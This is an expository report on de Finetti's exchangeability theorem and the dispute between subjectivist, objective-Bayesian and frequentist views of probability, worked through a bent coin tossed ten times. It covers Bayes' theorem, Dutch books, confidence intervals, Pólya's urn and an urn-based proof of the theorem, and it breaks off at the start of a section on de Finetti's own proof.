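# De Finetti's exchangeability theorem and objectivity as agreement of posterior opinions

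## Tossing a bent coin: prior and posterior opinions

Around 1930 the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved a theorem about long runs of yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether a coin lands heads or a patient recovers. He showed that anyone who thinks the order of the outcomes carries no information, a judgement statisticians now call exchangeability, must reason as if each outcome came from an independent trial with the same unknown probability of success. He concluded that this unknown probability need not exist. He then had to explain why, if every probability is somebody's opinion, scientists who look at the same data so often end up agreeing. His answer, which later writers developed, was that people who start from different opinions come closer together as they take in the same evidence, and that the objectivity of science amounts to this agreement. Statisticians and philosophers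 still dispute both his conclusion and his explanation.

The running example in this report is a visibly bent coin that someone tosses ten times, in the same way each time, getting 7 heads. What should a person expect of toss 11, and why should a second person who watched the same tosses expect the same? For an ordinary coin, nearly everyone would say the probability of heads is one half. The bend removes the usual reason for that answer, because the two sides no longer look alike, and ten tosses are too few for the observed frequency of 7 in 10 to settle the question alone.

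### Bernoulli trials and Bayes' theorem

A coin toss is a Bernoulli trial, an event with two possible outcomes, success (here, heads) and failure, coded as 1 and 0. The textbook model of coin tossing, which Rossi sets out for a class in *Bayesian Coin Toss Inference*, assumes that the probability of heads, θ (theta), is the same for every toss and that each toss is independent of the others. Two events A and B are independent if P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B), so learning whether one occurred does not change the probability of the other.

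Under these assumptions, each sequence of 7 heads and 3 tails has probability θ⁷(1 − θ)³, whatever its order. There are 120 such sequences, so the probability of 7 heads in 10 tosses is 120 × θ⁷(1 − θ)³.

Many repeated events do not fit the model. De Finetti gave some examples in a 1928 paper, available in English as *A translation of "The characteristic function of a random phenomenon"* (Alvarez-Melis and Broderick, 2015). A marksman improves with practice and then tires, so the hits bunch together. Rainy days also bunch together, while a neighbour shaves at fairly regular intervals. A coin always thrown in the same way does fit the model, even if nobody is sure the coin is fair, because nothing about the coin or the throw would favour heads early and tails late.

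The other tool is conditional probability. P(A | B), the probability of A given B, equals P(A and B) / P(B). Since "A and B" is the same event as "B and A", P(A | B) × P(B) must equal P(B | A) × P(A). Write H for a hypothesis about the coin and D for the data, rearrange, and the result is Bayes' theorem:

P(H | D) = P(D | H) × P(H) / P(D)

P(H) is a person's prior, the opinion before taking the data into account, and P(H | D) is the posterior, the opinion afterwards.

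Now let Anna, who has seen the bend but no tosses, consider just two hypotheses. Either the bend has done nothing and θ = 0.5, or it favours heads and θ = 0.7. She gives each a prior weight of 0.5. (A real person would want more than two candidates, but two are enough to show the mechanism.)

If θ = 0.5, the probability of 7 heads in 10 is 120 × 0.5¹⁰ = 0.117. If θ = 0.7, it is 120 × 0.7⁷ × 0.3³ = 0.267. Multiplying each by its prior weight and adding the results gives P(D) = 0.0586 + 0.1334 = 0.1920. So Anna's posterior weight on θ = 0.7 is 0.1334 / 0.1920 = 0.695, and her weight on θ = 0.5 is 0.305. The factor 120 appears in every term and cancels, which is why the order of the heads does not affect her posterior weights.

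Her expectation for toss 11 is the average of the two hypotheses under the new weights: 0.695 × 0.7 + 0.305 × 0.5 = 0.639. Before any toss, it was 0.6. The ten tosses have raised it by only about four percentage points, to a value between 0.5 and the observed 0.7.

The tosses are independent for somebody who knows θ, but not for Anna. A head on the first toss would raise her expectation for the second from 0.6 to 0.617. If she treated the tosses as independent, no number of heads would change her expectation for the next toss. De Finetti proved in the 1928 paper that, among people who think the order irrelevant, only those who take the probability as known from the start keep their opinion unchanged after a success.

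### Degrees of belief as betting prices

On de Finetti's view, Anna's probability of 0.639 is her degree of belief, and a bet can measure it. *The subjective theory* (Gillies, 2000) describes the procedure. Anna names a price for a ticket that pays $1 if toss 11 shows heads. An opponent then decides whether to sell her such tickets at that price or buy them from her, and how many. Because Anna does not know which the opponent will choose, she gains nothing by naming a price above or below her degree of belief. Gillies compares her to a stock-market dealer asked to value a share by a customer who has not said whether he wants to buy or sell. The stakes have to be small relative to her fortune but large enough to make her think. De Finetti ran a similar exercise in which his students put prices on Italian football results, and the porter, whom he invited to join in, nearly always did best.

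Gillies thinks the measure works for many beliefs but not for belief in a universal scientific law. De Finetti conceded that exact numbers are a fiction, though one that makes the calculations possible. Late in life he replaced betting with scoring rules, which grade forecasters on how their forecasts turn out. These problems matter little for a single coin toss, whose result everybody sees a moment later.

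Betting also gives people a reason to obey the laws of probability. Suppose Ben, who has watched the same ten tosses, prices the heads ticket at 70 cents, but also feels that tails is overdue and prices the tails ticket at 45 cents. The opponent sells him both. Ben pays $1.15 and collects exactly $1 whichever side comes up, so he is certain to lose 15 cents. If his two prices came to less than $1, the opponent would buy both tickets from him and Ben would lose again. He avoids a certain loss only if his prices add up to $1. Philosophers call a set of bets that guarantees a loss a Dutch book, and de Finetti called a person coherent if their prices do not allow one. Cifarelli and Regazzini (1996) state his general condition in *De Finetti's Contribution to Probability and Statistics*: for any finite set of events and any stakes, the total gain must not be positive in every case or negative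 in every case. Prices meet this condition if and only if they satisfy the axioms of probability, a result that Gillies names after both de Finetti and the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey.

The result also covers conditional probabilities, through bets that are cancelled and refunded if the condition fails. Suppose Ben puts 0.60 on heads at toss 11, and 0.70 on heads at toss 12 given heads at toss 11. Then he must put 0.42, the product, on heads at both tosses. If he puts 0.50 on it instead, three bets at his prices will together lose him 8 cents whatever the coin does. Bayes' theorem follows from using this multiplication rule twice, so the prices a coherent person holds at any one moment must satisfy it. If Anna also adopts her conditional prices as her new opinion once the data arrive, she is making a further commitment, called conditionalization, which philosophers defend with separate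 arguments.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* lists the obvious reasons why a sure loss might not worry Ben. He can refuse to bet, he may never meet an opponent clever enough to exploit him, and an opponent who took the opposite side of the same bets would hand him a sure gain. These reasons count against the idea that incoherence is bad because it costs money. They count less against the reading Ramsey and de Finetti favoured, on which incoherence is a kind of inconsistency. Ben has valued a guaranteed dollar at $1.15, which is a mistake whether or not anybody trades with him, although philosophers disagree about how close it comes to a logical contradiction.

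### Coherent people can disagree

Coherence constrains how a person's prices fit together, but little else. Cifarelli and Regazzini report a theorem of de Finetti's that implies any price from 0 to 1 for a single event belongs to some coherent system of prices. So 0.02 and 0.98 are both coherent prices for heads on toss 11.

Less eccentric people also differ. The lecture slides *Discrete Binary Distributions* (Rasmussen, 2016) compare two learners with different priors. The first gives equal weight to every value of θ between 0 and 1, which is equivalent to adding one imaginary head and one imaginary tail to the record and using the resulting frequency of heads as the prediction. The second adds three of each. After one real head, the first learner gives another head a probability of 2/3, and the second gives it 4/7. Rasmussen also considers a person who puts 0.8 on "fair" and 0.2 on "bent";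 the table below applies those weights to Anna's two hypotheses.

| Opinion before the tosses | Heads on toss 1 | Heads on toss 11, after 7 heads in 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Certain that θ = 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 0.8 on θ = 0.5, 0.2 on θ = 0.7 | 0.540 | 0.573 |
| Three imaginary heads and three tails | 0.500 | 0.625 |
| Anna: equal weights on θ = 0.5 and θ = 0.7 | 0.600 | 0.639 |
| Equal weight on every value of θ | 0.500 | 0.667 |

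All five are coherent. Three of them agree about the first toss but disagree about the eleventh, because they held the same expectation with different firmness. In the last row, the probability of another success after r successes and s failures is (r + 1) / (r + s + 2), here 8/12. De Finetti derived this old rule in 1928 and remarked that people often used it "and even abused" it, since it holds only for somebody who initially thinks every frequency equally likely.

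Ramsey's *Truth and Probability* reports the economist John Maynard Keynes's view that the evidence fixes the proper degree of belief, so anyone who holds a different one on the same evidence is wrong. Ramsey replied that he could not perceive the logical relations on which Keynes relied, and suspected that other people could not either. The title of De Finetti's best-known work distinguishes the logical laws of foresight from its subjective sources. The laws follow from coherence, but they leave the prior to each person, so Ben need not share Anna's.

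### De Finetti and his texts

De Finetti (1906–1985), born in Innsbruck to Italian parents, studied engineering in Milan before taking a degree in mathematics in 1927. Cifarelli and Regazzini note that he never attended a course in probability or statistics; a biologist's paper on heredity interested him in the subject. He worked at the national statistics institute in Rome until 1931 and then as an actuary for the insurer Assicurazioni Generali in Trieste. He won a competition for a university chair there, but a law of the fascist period kept bachelors out of public posts. He had to wait until 1947, according to Cifarelli and Regazzini, or 1950, according to Piccinini, di Poppa and Arden's *Guide to the Bruno de Finetti Papers, 1924-2000* (2004). He presented his first results on exchangeable events at the mathematicians' congress in Bologna in September 1928. A longer version appeared in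 1930, two years before the congress proceedings, and a philosophical manifesto, *Probabilismo*, followed in 1931. He joined the mathematics to the philosophy in lectures in Paris in 1935, published in 1937 as *La prévision: ses lois logiques, ses sources subjectives*. Ramsey had written a similar theory of degrees of belief in 1926, but it was published only in 1931, after his death, and neither man knew of the other's work while developing his own. English-speaking statisticians took notice of de Finetti in the 1950s, when the American L. J. Savage introduced his writings. His treatise *Theory of Probability* (1970 in Italian, 1974–75 in English) restated his whole position.

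### The parties to the dispute

Classical, or frequentist, statisticians treat θ as a fixed, unknown number. From 7 heads in 10 tosses they estimate it as 0.7, with a confidence interval to show how far off the estimate might be. They would reject Anna's posterior weight of 0.695 on θ = 0.7 because, in their view, θ either is 0.7 or is not, and probability applies to repeatable outcomes.

Subjectivists such as Ramsey, de Finetti and Savage hold that a probability is a person's degree of belief, constrained only by coherence. De Finetti opened his treatise with the sentence "PROBABILITY DOES NOT EXIST". Costa (2026) explains in *What De Finetti Really Meant When He Said "PROBABILITY DOES NOT EXIST"* that de Finetti was denying that probabilities are properties of the world, as masses and temperatures are, not that people have them. A subjectivist can find Anna's 0.639 more sensible than another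 coherent figure, but cannot call the other figure an error.

Objective Bayesians use priors and Bayes' theorem, as Anna does, but they want a rule to fix the prior. Costa cites the physicist E. T. Jaynes, who held that two rational people with the same information should, at least ideally, assign the same probabilities. On this view, if Anna and Ben have seen the same bend and the same ten tosses and still assign different probabilities, at least one of them has made a mistake.

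Believers in chance think that the coin, thrown in this way, has a probability of landing heads that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. Some of them explain it as a propensity, a built-in tendency to produce the outcome. In Scientific American's *Probability Probably Doesn't Exist*, the statistician David Spiegelhalter calls this idea "semimystical", but allows that it may be reasonable to speak of "the" probability for dice, roulette wheels and spun coins. Someone can believe in chances and also have degrees of belief about them, as Anna seems to in her calculation. She spread her weights over two values of θ, which are most naturally read as two guesses about a fact concerning the coin. De Finetti had to show that she could do the same calculation without assuming that any such fact exists.

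## The classical view: one fixed, unknown probability

Clara, a classical statistician, has watched the same ten tosses as Anna and Ben. She thinks the coin has a fixed, unknown probability θ of landing heads. This probability measures the coin's tendency to land heads when thrown in this way, which shows up as a stable proportion of heads over a long run of tosses.

Jerzy Neyman, who built much of classical statistics with Egon Pearson, jokingly credited this idea to the first crook who loaded a die. In *Frequentist Probability and Frequentist Statistics*, Neyman (1977) writes that the crook must have noticed that a die falls on each side with a persistent frequency, which is a measurable property of the die, like its size and weight. The crook then changed the frequencies and made money from people who had not noticed. The frequency also depends on how the object is thrown. In *Outline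 of a Theory of Statistical Estimation*, Neyman (1937) remarks that if somebody tosses just any coin many times, the frequency of heads will very probably not approach one half. Getting one half requires a well-balanced coin and a suitable way of tossing it.

### From θ to the observed frequency

Clara uses the textbook model from the previous section. From its two assumptions, a constant θ and independent tosses, Jacob Bernoulli proved the law of large numbers, published in 1713, which links θ to the frequency that people actually see. The modern proof is short. The variance of one toss, scored 1 or 0 (the average squared distance from its mean, θ), is θ(1 − θ), which is never more than 1/4. Variances of independent quantities add up, so the frequency of heads in n tosses has variance θ(1 − θ)/n. Chebyshev's inequality limits the probability that a quantity lands a distance ε or more from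 its mean to at most its variance divided by ε². Therefore

P(|frequency − θ| ≥ ε) ≤ θ(1 − θ)/(nε²) ≤ 1/(4nε²)

The last expression does not contain θ, so Clara can use it without knowing θ. In 10,000 tosses, the probability that the frequency misses θ by 0.05 or more is at most 1%. In ten tosses, the same formula shows only that the probability of a miss of 0.2 or more is at most 0.625, which is a very weak guarantee. The proof also assumes that the tosses are independent. If every toss copied the first, the frequency would stay at 0 or 1, and Clara would learn nothing more about θ from further tosses.

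The law of large numbers starts from θ and reaches a conclusion about frequencies that is itself a probability, so it does not prove that a real coin's frequency of heads will settle near θ. In *Recent Suggestions for the Reconciliation of Theories of Probability* (1951), de Finetti thought this gap defeated any attempt to derive probabilities from frequencies without starting from somebody's beliefs, and he compared such attempts to building a perpetual motion machine. Neyman had taken a more modest position in 1937. He wrote that his mathematics did not depend on whether real frequencies settle down but that its applications did, and he justified those applications by experience with roulette wheels and tables of random numbers. That seems a fair answer, though it makes the link between probability and frequency an empirical assumption rather than a theorem.

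### Why θ gets no prior

Anna put a weight of 0.5 on θ = 0.7. Clara will not assign it a weight at all, for a reason Neyman gave. For him, a random variable is a quantity whose value depends on the outcome of a random experiment. He did not know the 1,000th decimal of π, but it was not a random variable, because no experiment could change it. (A decimal picked at random from the expansion of π would be one.) Like that decimal, θ is fixed but unknown. This coin has θ = 0.7 either always or never, so the probability that θ = 0.7 is 1 or 0, and Clara cannot tell which without knowing θ.

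Neyman's second reason was that even where θ does vary, hardly anybody knows its distribution. He later gave the example of a clinic that measures blood sugar in thousands of patients. The true levels differ from patient to patient, and their distribution could properly serve as a prior in Bayes' theorem. But the clinic has only measurements, which contain errors. Neyman did not reject Bayes' theorem itself, and he praised Herbert Robbins's "empirical Bayes" method, which addresses this difficulty.

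The mathematician Richard von Mises, who defined probability as a limiting frequency, rejected the argument from constancy. In his 1940 address *On the Foundations of Probability and Statistics*, he argued that estimation always involves a range of urns from which somebody might be drawing, each with its own θ. If a machine made thousands of bent coins, the frequency of each θ among them would be a valid prior, and Bayes' theorem would solve the estimation problem completely. But he thought people almost never know that frequency. He also refused to give a probability to an isolated fact, such as whether Napoleon was a historical person, so he would have no prior for a single bent coin that belongs to no such series.

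R. A. Fisher objected to the extra assumption. Inverse probability, the old name for reasoning from data to causes with Bayes' theorem, needs a postulate about θ before the data arrive. In *The Logic of Inductive Inference* (1935), Fisher set out to do without one. He used the likelihood, the probability of the observed data regarded as a function of θ. For 7 heads in 10 tosses, it is greatest at θ = 0.7, where it is 2.3 times its value at θ = 0.5. Anna used the same ratio but multiplied it by her prior weights. Fisher was not quite as strict as Neyman, however. With his "fiducial argument", he tried to get probabilities for θ from the data alone, which Neyman dismissed as a collection of assertions that contradict each other.

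### A confidence interval for the bent coin

What can Clara say about θ, then? She can go through every value from 0 to 1 and strike out those that make 7 heads surprising. To get a 95% interval, she strikes out a value if it gives 7 or more heads a probability of 2.5% or less, or if it gives 7 or fewer heads a probability of 2.5% or less. If θ were 0.3, she would see 7 or more heads only 1.1% of the time, so 0.3 goes. If θ were 0.5, she would see them 17.2% of the time, so 0.5 stays. The lower end of the interval is the θ that solves

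120θ⁷(1 − θ)³ + 45θ⁸(1 − θ)² + 10θ⁹(1 − θ) + θ¹⁰ = 0.025

which is 0.348. The upper end is the θ at which 7 or fewer heads has probability 0.025, which is 0.933. So Clara reports that θ lies between about 0.35 and 0.93. The interval is wide, and a fair coin is well inside it.

She could have done the sums for every possible count before anyone tossed the coin:

| Heads in 10 tosses | 95% interval for θ | Probability of this count if θ = 0.5 | Probability of this count if θ = 0.7 |
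|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 0.31 | 0.001 | 0.000 |
| 1 | 0.003 to 0.45 | 0.010 | 0.000 |
| 2 | 0.03 to 0.56 | 0.044 | 0.001 |
| 3 | 0.07 to 0.65 | 0.117 | 0.009 |
| 4 | 0.12 to 0.74 | 0.205 | 0.037 |
| 5 | 0.19 to 0.81 | 0.246 | 0.103 |
| 6 | 0.26 to 0.88 | 0.205 | 0.200 |
| 7 | 0.35 to 0.93 | 0.117 | 0.267 |
| 8 | 0.44 to 0.97 | 0.044 | 0.233 |
| 9 | 0.56 to 0.997 | 0.010 | 0.121 |
| 10 | 0.69 to 1 | 0.001 | 0.028 |

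The 95% describes this whole table, not any one row. If θ is 0.5, Clara's interval misses it only when she gets 0, 1, 9 or 10 heads, which happens 2.1% of the time. If θ is 0.7, her interval misses it only when she gets 3 heads or fewer, which happens 1.1% of the time. The same reasoning works for any other θ. The interval misses the true value only if the count falls among the extreme high counts or the extreme low counts for that value, and by construction each group has a probability of at most 2.5%. Since this holds at each θ separately, Clara never has to say which values are more plausible, and so she needs no prior. (Because the number of heads jumps from one whole number to the next, she cannot hit 95% exactly. Neyman allows "at least" in such cases.)

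Once the coin has come up heads 7 times, the interval from 0.35 to 0.93 either contains θ or it does not. Neyman pointed out that treating 95% as the probability that this particular interval contains θ leads to absurdities, such as a 95% probability that 5 lies between 1 and 3. The 95% guarantee holds even if Clara doesn't keep tossing the same coin. She can estimate θ for a coin today and a cure rate tomorrow, and in the long run at least 95% of her intervals will contain the true value, provided that her models are correct.

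Anna can accept the guarantee too. Before the tosses, she would calculate the probability that Clara's interval will contain θ as the average of 97.9% and 98.9%, which is 98.4%. Someone with a different prior would average different numbers, all at least 95%. So everybody who accepts the model agrees about the procedure in advance, but they may disagree afterwards. Anna is now certain that θ lies between 0.35 and 0.93, because both of her candidates do. If the coin had never landed heads, she would have been certain that Clara's interval, 0 to 0.31, was wrong. *Confidence intervals for the Poisson distribution* (2025) accepts the consequence that frequentist statistics yields no statement about the true value without a further step using Bayes' theorem.

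### De Finetti's defective items

De Finetti conceded in 1951 that the classical theory was correct in itself, but he doubted that its guarantee was what people wanted. If every item in a factory is defective, an inspector who accepts every hundredth item without looking at it makes the wrong decision only 1% of the time. This rule meets a requirement that errors stay below 5%, even though every acceptance is a mistake. De Finetti thought nobody would call such a rule reasonable.

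Neyman and Pearson would not have called it reasonable either. Their 1933 theory distinguishes two errors, which here are accepting a defective item and rejecting a good one. The inspector limits the probability of the more serious error, then looks within that limit for the rule with the greatest power, meaning the highest probability of avoiding the other error. De Finetti's inspector accepts 1% of defective items but also only 1% of good ones, so the power is 0.01. Neyman said that an experiment with an error rate of 0.01 and a power of 0.02 was not worth performing. Ten coin tosses also give little power. If Clara declares that the coin favours heads only when she sees 9 or 10 heads, she will be wrong about a fair coin 1.1% of the time, but she will detect a coin with θ = 0.7 only 15% of the time. With 100 tosses and a threshold of 59 heads, she would be wrong about a fair coin 4.4% of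 the time and detect the other about 99% of the time.

Neyman applied a similar standard to intervals. He had a computer simulate 100 experiments, each with ten numbers drawn uniformly at random between 0 and an unknown limit. For each experiment, he calculated one interval for the limit from the average of the ten numbers and another from the largest. Both kinds of interval contained the true limit about 90% of the time, as designed, but those based on the largest number were much narrower.

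Considering power rules out the lazy inspector, but de Finetti's point also applies to a better one. Suppose she uses a gauge that passes 1% of defective items and 90% of good ones. Out of 10,000 items, half of them good, she accepts 4,500 good items and 50 defective ones, so about 1% of her acceptances are wrong. If only 10 of the 10,000 are good, she accepts 9 good items and about 100 defective ones, so about 92% of her acceptances are wrong. If none is good, all of her acceptances are wrong, as in de Finetti's example. The buyer cares about the percentage of accepted items that are defective, and nobody can calculate it without the proportion of good items, which acts as a prior. In a factory, Clara can reasonably reply that this proportion is a frequency she can try to measure, as Neyman's clinic does with its patients. She has nothing comparable to measure for a single bent coin.

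Her method does not remove personal judgement entirely, either. Neyman argues that people choose for themselves which error to limit first. In his example, a manufacturer will think it worse to condemn a harmless food additive, while a consumer will think it worse to approve one that causes cancer. He also allows that two statisticians with different ideas of a good interval may report 1 to 3 and 4 to 5 from the same data.

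### What "the same probability" means for one toss

De Finetti also objected to the model itself. Clara assumes that θ is the same at toss 4 as at toss 11. But von Mises insisted that a probability belongs only to a "collective", an endless sequence of repeated events, and never to a single event. De Finetti wrote that he had never understood what a constant probability could mean to someone who held this view, since constancy is a claim about individual trials. In *Bayesianism*, de Finetti (1974) later wrote that calling separate events "trials" of one event is a verbal trick that hides all the ways in which they may differ.

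Von Mises translated constancy and independence into properties of the whole sequence, leaving no claim about toss 11 on its own. He required that the limiting frequency of heads stay the same in any subsequence chosen by a rule that uses only earlier results, as a gambler with a system would choose. The frequency must still be θ among the tosses that follow a head, for example, or among every third toss. This is consistent, but any ten results, or any ten million, could begin a sequence with any limit, so no finite record settles what θ is. *Reviving Frequentism* (2021) replies that every interpretation of probability has trouble telling people which numbers to assign. That is true, but it does not help Clara choose a probability for her coin.

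A better answer is to give up the definition and keep the methods. Lin (2024), in *Frequentist Statistics as Internalist Reliabilism*, argues that frequentism, despite its name, is a view about inference. Frequentists judge a method by how reliable it would be in every possible world that fits the background assumptions, and they can leave open whether the probabilities of error in those worlds are frequencies, propensities or something more basic. Clara, for example, can deduce from her model alone that her interval will miss at most 5% of the time, whatever the true value of θ. If she takes θ to be a propensity, toss 11 can have a probability of its own and de Finetti's complaint does not apply to her, but she then has to explain chance as a feature of the world. She can also use Bayesian methods, as Borsboom (2025) regularly does while arguing for pluralism in *In defense of frequentism*.

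Hennig (2020), in *Frequentism-as-model*, requires less. De Finetti had observed that no two tosses are identical, because people can tell them apart. Hennig agrees, but holds that a statistician who treats them as identical is only deciding to ignore the differences for the time being, and can check that decision against the data. Suppose the ten tosses had come out as seven heads followed by three tails. Of the 120 possible orders of these results, all equally probable under Clara's model, only two keep all the heads together and all the tails together. Such a pattern has a probability of 1.7%, which would give her reason to doubt the model. But each of the other 118 orders is individually just as improbable, so she has to decide which patterns count as suspicious, and Hennig acknowledges that this takes subjective judgement. In Hennig's view, Bayesians face the same decision when they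 treat outcomes as exchangeable.

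## De Finetti's theorem on exchangeable sequences

Clara assumes that θ is the same at every toss and that the tosses are independent. De Finetti started instead from a single judgement, that the order of the results does not affect their probability. In the 1928 paper that Alvarez-Melis and Broderick translated, he considered trials that one could repeat, or imagine repeating, indefinitely. He called them a "random phenomenon" if all sequences of n trials with the same number of successes have the same probability. In 1937 he called such events "équivalents", and the modern word is exchangeable.

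### What exchangeability requires

A person's opinion about a series of tosses is exchangeable if, for every n, the person gives the same probability to any sequence of n results as to every rearrangement of it. The probability of a sequence then depends only on how many heads and tails it contains. In general, an opinion about ten tosses consists of 1,024 probabilities, one for each possible sequence. An exchangeable opinion needs only 11, one for each possible number of heads.

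It follows that heads has the same probability at toss 4 as at toss 11, because the person could swap the two tosses without changing any probability. For the same reason, heads at both of these tosses is as probable as heads at the first two. Clara had to assume that the coin has a constant property to get these results, whereas here the constancy is a feature of the person's opinion.

De Finetti offered a practical test for exchangeability. Suppose all seven heads had come first in the ten tosses. A person might attribute this to luck, or to some circumstance, such as a tiring arm, that would probably produce a similar order in another run. Someone who would attribute any pattern in the order to luck has an exchangeable opinion.

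Independent tosses with a constant θ are always exchangeable, because the order in which their probabilities are multiplied makes no difference. Exchangeable tosses need not be independent, however. Anna gives heads-then-tails and tails-then-heads the same probability, 0.5 × 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.21 = 0.23, but a first head raises her probability of a second.

Exchangeability still rules out many probability assignments. Suppose someone gives heads a probability of 0.5 on the first toss and thinks that each later toss has a 0.7 probability of repeating the one before. Before seeing any tosses, this person gives heads a probability of 0.5 on every toss, but gives heads, heads, tails a probability of 0.105 and heads, tails, heads only 0.045, even though both sequences have two heads and one tail.

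### Pólya's urn

Somebody puts one white ball and one black ball in an urn, draws a ball at random, and puts it back together with another ball of the same colour. They repeat this for as long as they like. The scheme is known as Pólya's urn, after the mathematician George Pólya. The draws are clearly not independent, because each white ball makes another white ball more probable. Yet the order of the colours makes no difference, as the three ways of drawing two whites and a black show:

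| Order | First draw | Second draw | Third draw | Probability of the sequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White, white, black | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/4 | 1/12 |
| White, black, white | 1/2 | 1/3 | 2/4 | 1/12 |
| Black, white, white | 1/2 | 1/3 | 2/4 | 1/12 |

The same thing happens with longer sequences. The denominators are 2, 3, 4 and so on, because the urn gains one ball per draw. The urn holds one white ball at the first white draw, whenever it comes, two at the second, and so on, and the same pattern holds for black. So any sequence of r whites and s blacks has probability r! × s! / (r + s + 1)!, whatever its order.

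Now suppose that somebody picks θ at random, with every value from 0 to 1 equally likely, and then makes a coin with that θ and tosses it. The probability of heads, heads, tails is the average of θ²(1 − θ) over all values of θ:

∫₀¹ θ²(1 − θ) dθ = 1/3 − 1/4 = 1/12

The agreement holds for every r and s because the integral of θʳ(1 − θ)ˢ is r! × s! / (r + s + 1)!. No record of results, however long, could help anyone tell which of the two processes produced it, even though the coin has a fixed θ and the proportion of white balls in the urn changes with every draw.

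De Finetti worked out this case in 1928, starting from the coin rather than the urn. He found that each possible number of successes in n trials has probability 1/(n + 1). In three draws from the urn, for example, 0, 1, 2 and 3 whites each have probability 1/4. After 7 whites and 3 blacks, the urn holds 8 white balls out of 12, so the next draw is white with probability 8/12. A person with equal weight on every θ gave the same probability for toss 11.

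Few urn schemes give exchangeable draws. If the person instead adds a ball of the opposite colour to the one drawn, the order of the draws matters, because white, white, black has probability 1/2 × 1/3 × 3/4 = 1/8, while white, black, white has probability 1/2 × 2/3 × 2/4 = 1/6. In *Exchangeable Urn Processes*, Hill, Lane and Sudderth (1987) proved that, within a broad class of urn schemes, draws are exchangeable only if the scheme is Pólya's, the draws are independent with a constant probability of each colour, or every draw is certain to give the same colour.

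### The theorem

De Finetti proved that every exchangeable opinion about an endless series of trials can be matched with a coin of uncertain θ, as the urn can. Code success as 1 and failure as 0. If a person's opinion about the endless series is exchangeable, there is exactly one distribution F over the numbers from 0 to 1 such that, for every n and every sequence x₁, …, xₙ containing r successes,

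P(x₁, …, xₙ) = ∫₀¹ θʳ(1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ʳ dF(θ)

The integral is a weighted average, over the values of θ, of the probability that independent trials would give to the sequence. F supplies the weights, and statisticians call it the mixing distribution. F need not be smooth. Anna's F puts a weight of 0.5 on each of θ = 0.5 and θ = 0.7, so her integral is the two-term sum that she worked out after the ten tosses. The F for Pólya's urn is spread evenly from 0 to 1. For a person who is certain that θ = 0.5, F puts all its weight there, and the formula reduces to Clara's model with a known θ.

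Conversely, if trials are independent with a constant θ, every ordering of the same outcomes has the same probability, so this also holds for any weighted average over values of θ.

The theorem also implies that the person must give probability 1 to the frequency of success converging to a limit as the trials go on, and that F is the person's distribution for that limit. In Pólya's urn, the probability that the proportion of whites ends up between 0.6 and 0.8 is 0.2. The theorem describes what someone with an exchangeable opinion has to expect, but whether the frequency of a real coin would settle down is an empirical question, as it was for Neyman.

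The formula has the same form as a Bayesian calculation with F as the prior for an unknown θ, so de Finetti concluded that nobody needs to believe that θ exists.

### A proof with urns

McGill University's *The de Finetti Representation Theorem* (2023) proves the theorem using little more than urns and one theorem about limits. Suppose a person has an exchangeable opinion about an endless series of coin tosses, and consider the sequence heads, heads, tails.

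First, suppose the person learns that the first N tosses contain s heads, but not where they fall. By exchangeability, all the ways of arranging s heads among N tosses are still equally probable. So the first three tosses are like three draws, without replacement, from an urn with N balls of which s say "heads". The probability of heads, heads, tails is then

s(s − 1)(N − s) / [N(N − 1)(N − 2)]

The person doesn't know s but has a probability for each possible value. Averaging the expression over s, weighted by those probabilities, gives the person's probability for heads, heads, tails. This holds exactly for every N from 3 upwards, and de Finetti began his 1928 calculations from the same relation.

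The second step is to put the balls back. If the draws were with replacement, the probability would be (s/N)²(1 − s/N), which is θ²(1 − θ) with the frequency s/N in place of θ. Suppose we number the balls and draw n of them with replacement. Given that no ball comes up twice, the draws have the same probabilities as draws without replacement. So the two methods' probabilities for any event differ by at most the probability that some ball comes up twice. There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs of draws, and each pair is the same ball with probability 1/N, so the difference is at most n(n − 1)/(2N). With 70% heads in the urn, the probability of heads, heads, tails with replacement is 0.147 for any number of balls. Without replacement it is 0.175 for 10 balls, 0.1494 for 100 and 0.1472 for 1,000.

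The bound on the disagreement does not depend on s, so it also holds for the average over s. If F_N is the person's distribution for the frequency of heads in the first N tosses, then their probability for heads, heads, tails differs from the average of θ²(1 − θ) under F_N by at most 3/N.

The last step is to let N grow. Helly's theorem guarantees that some subsequence of the distributions F_N, perhaps F₁₀, F₁₀₀, F₁,₀₀₀ and so on, converges to a distribution F on the interval from 0 to 1, whether or not the full sequence does. Since θ²(1 − θ) is a continuous function, its average under those F_N converges to its average under F. The difference between its average under F_N and the person's probability for heads, heads, tails shrinks to zero as N grows, and that probability doesn't depend on N, so it must equal the integral of θ²(1 − θ) with respect to F. The same argument works for any other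 finite sequence, with the same F, because F_N is an opinion about the frequency and doesn't depend on which sequence is considered.

Every convergent subsequence leads to the same F. By the formula, the average of θⁿ under F is the person's probability of n heads in a row, so any other candidate for F would have the same averages of θ, θ², θ³ and so on. Two distributions on the interval from 0 to 1 that agree on all of these must be identical, because polynomials can approximate any continuous function on that interval as closely as one likes. So F is unique, and the whole sequence of distributions F_N converges to it.

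It remains to show that the frequency itself settles down, since F_N could converge even if the frequency kept moving about. Let p₁ be the person's probability for heads on one toss and p₂ the probability for heads on two. The average squared difference between the frequency after m tosses and the frequency after a larger number n works out as

(p₁ − p₂)(1/m − 1/n)

which goes to zero as m grows. For Pólya's urn, p₁ − p₂ is 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6, so the frequencies after 100 and after 10,000 draws typically differ by about 0.04. The strong law of large numbers, applied to each θ separately, gives the full result that the frequency converges with probability 1.

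Mundici (2021), in *De Finetti for mathematics undergraduates*, carries out the urn argument using the algebra of events and some long sums instead of random variables and integrals. His version of the theorem is that an opinion is exchangeable if and only if averages over finitely many values of θ can approximate it as closely as one likes. Anna's average over her two candidates is a crude example. She could get close to any other exchangeable opinion by taking more candidates and adjusting their weights.

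### De Finetti's route through runs of successes

De Finetti proved the theorem differently. In 1928 he used characteristic functions, which encode a distribution as a power series. The coefficients of his series came from the probabilities that the first n trials all succeed, which he wrote as ω with an index (here ω₁, ω₂, ω₃ and so on). In 1937 he built the theorem directly on these probabilities.

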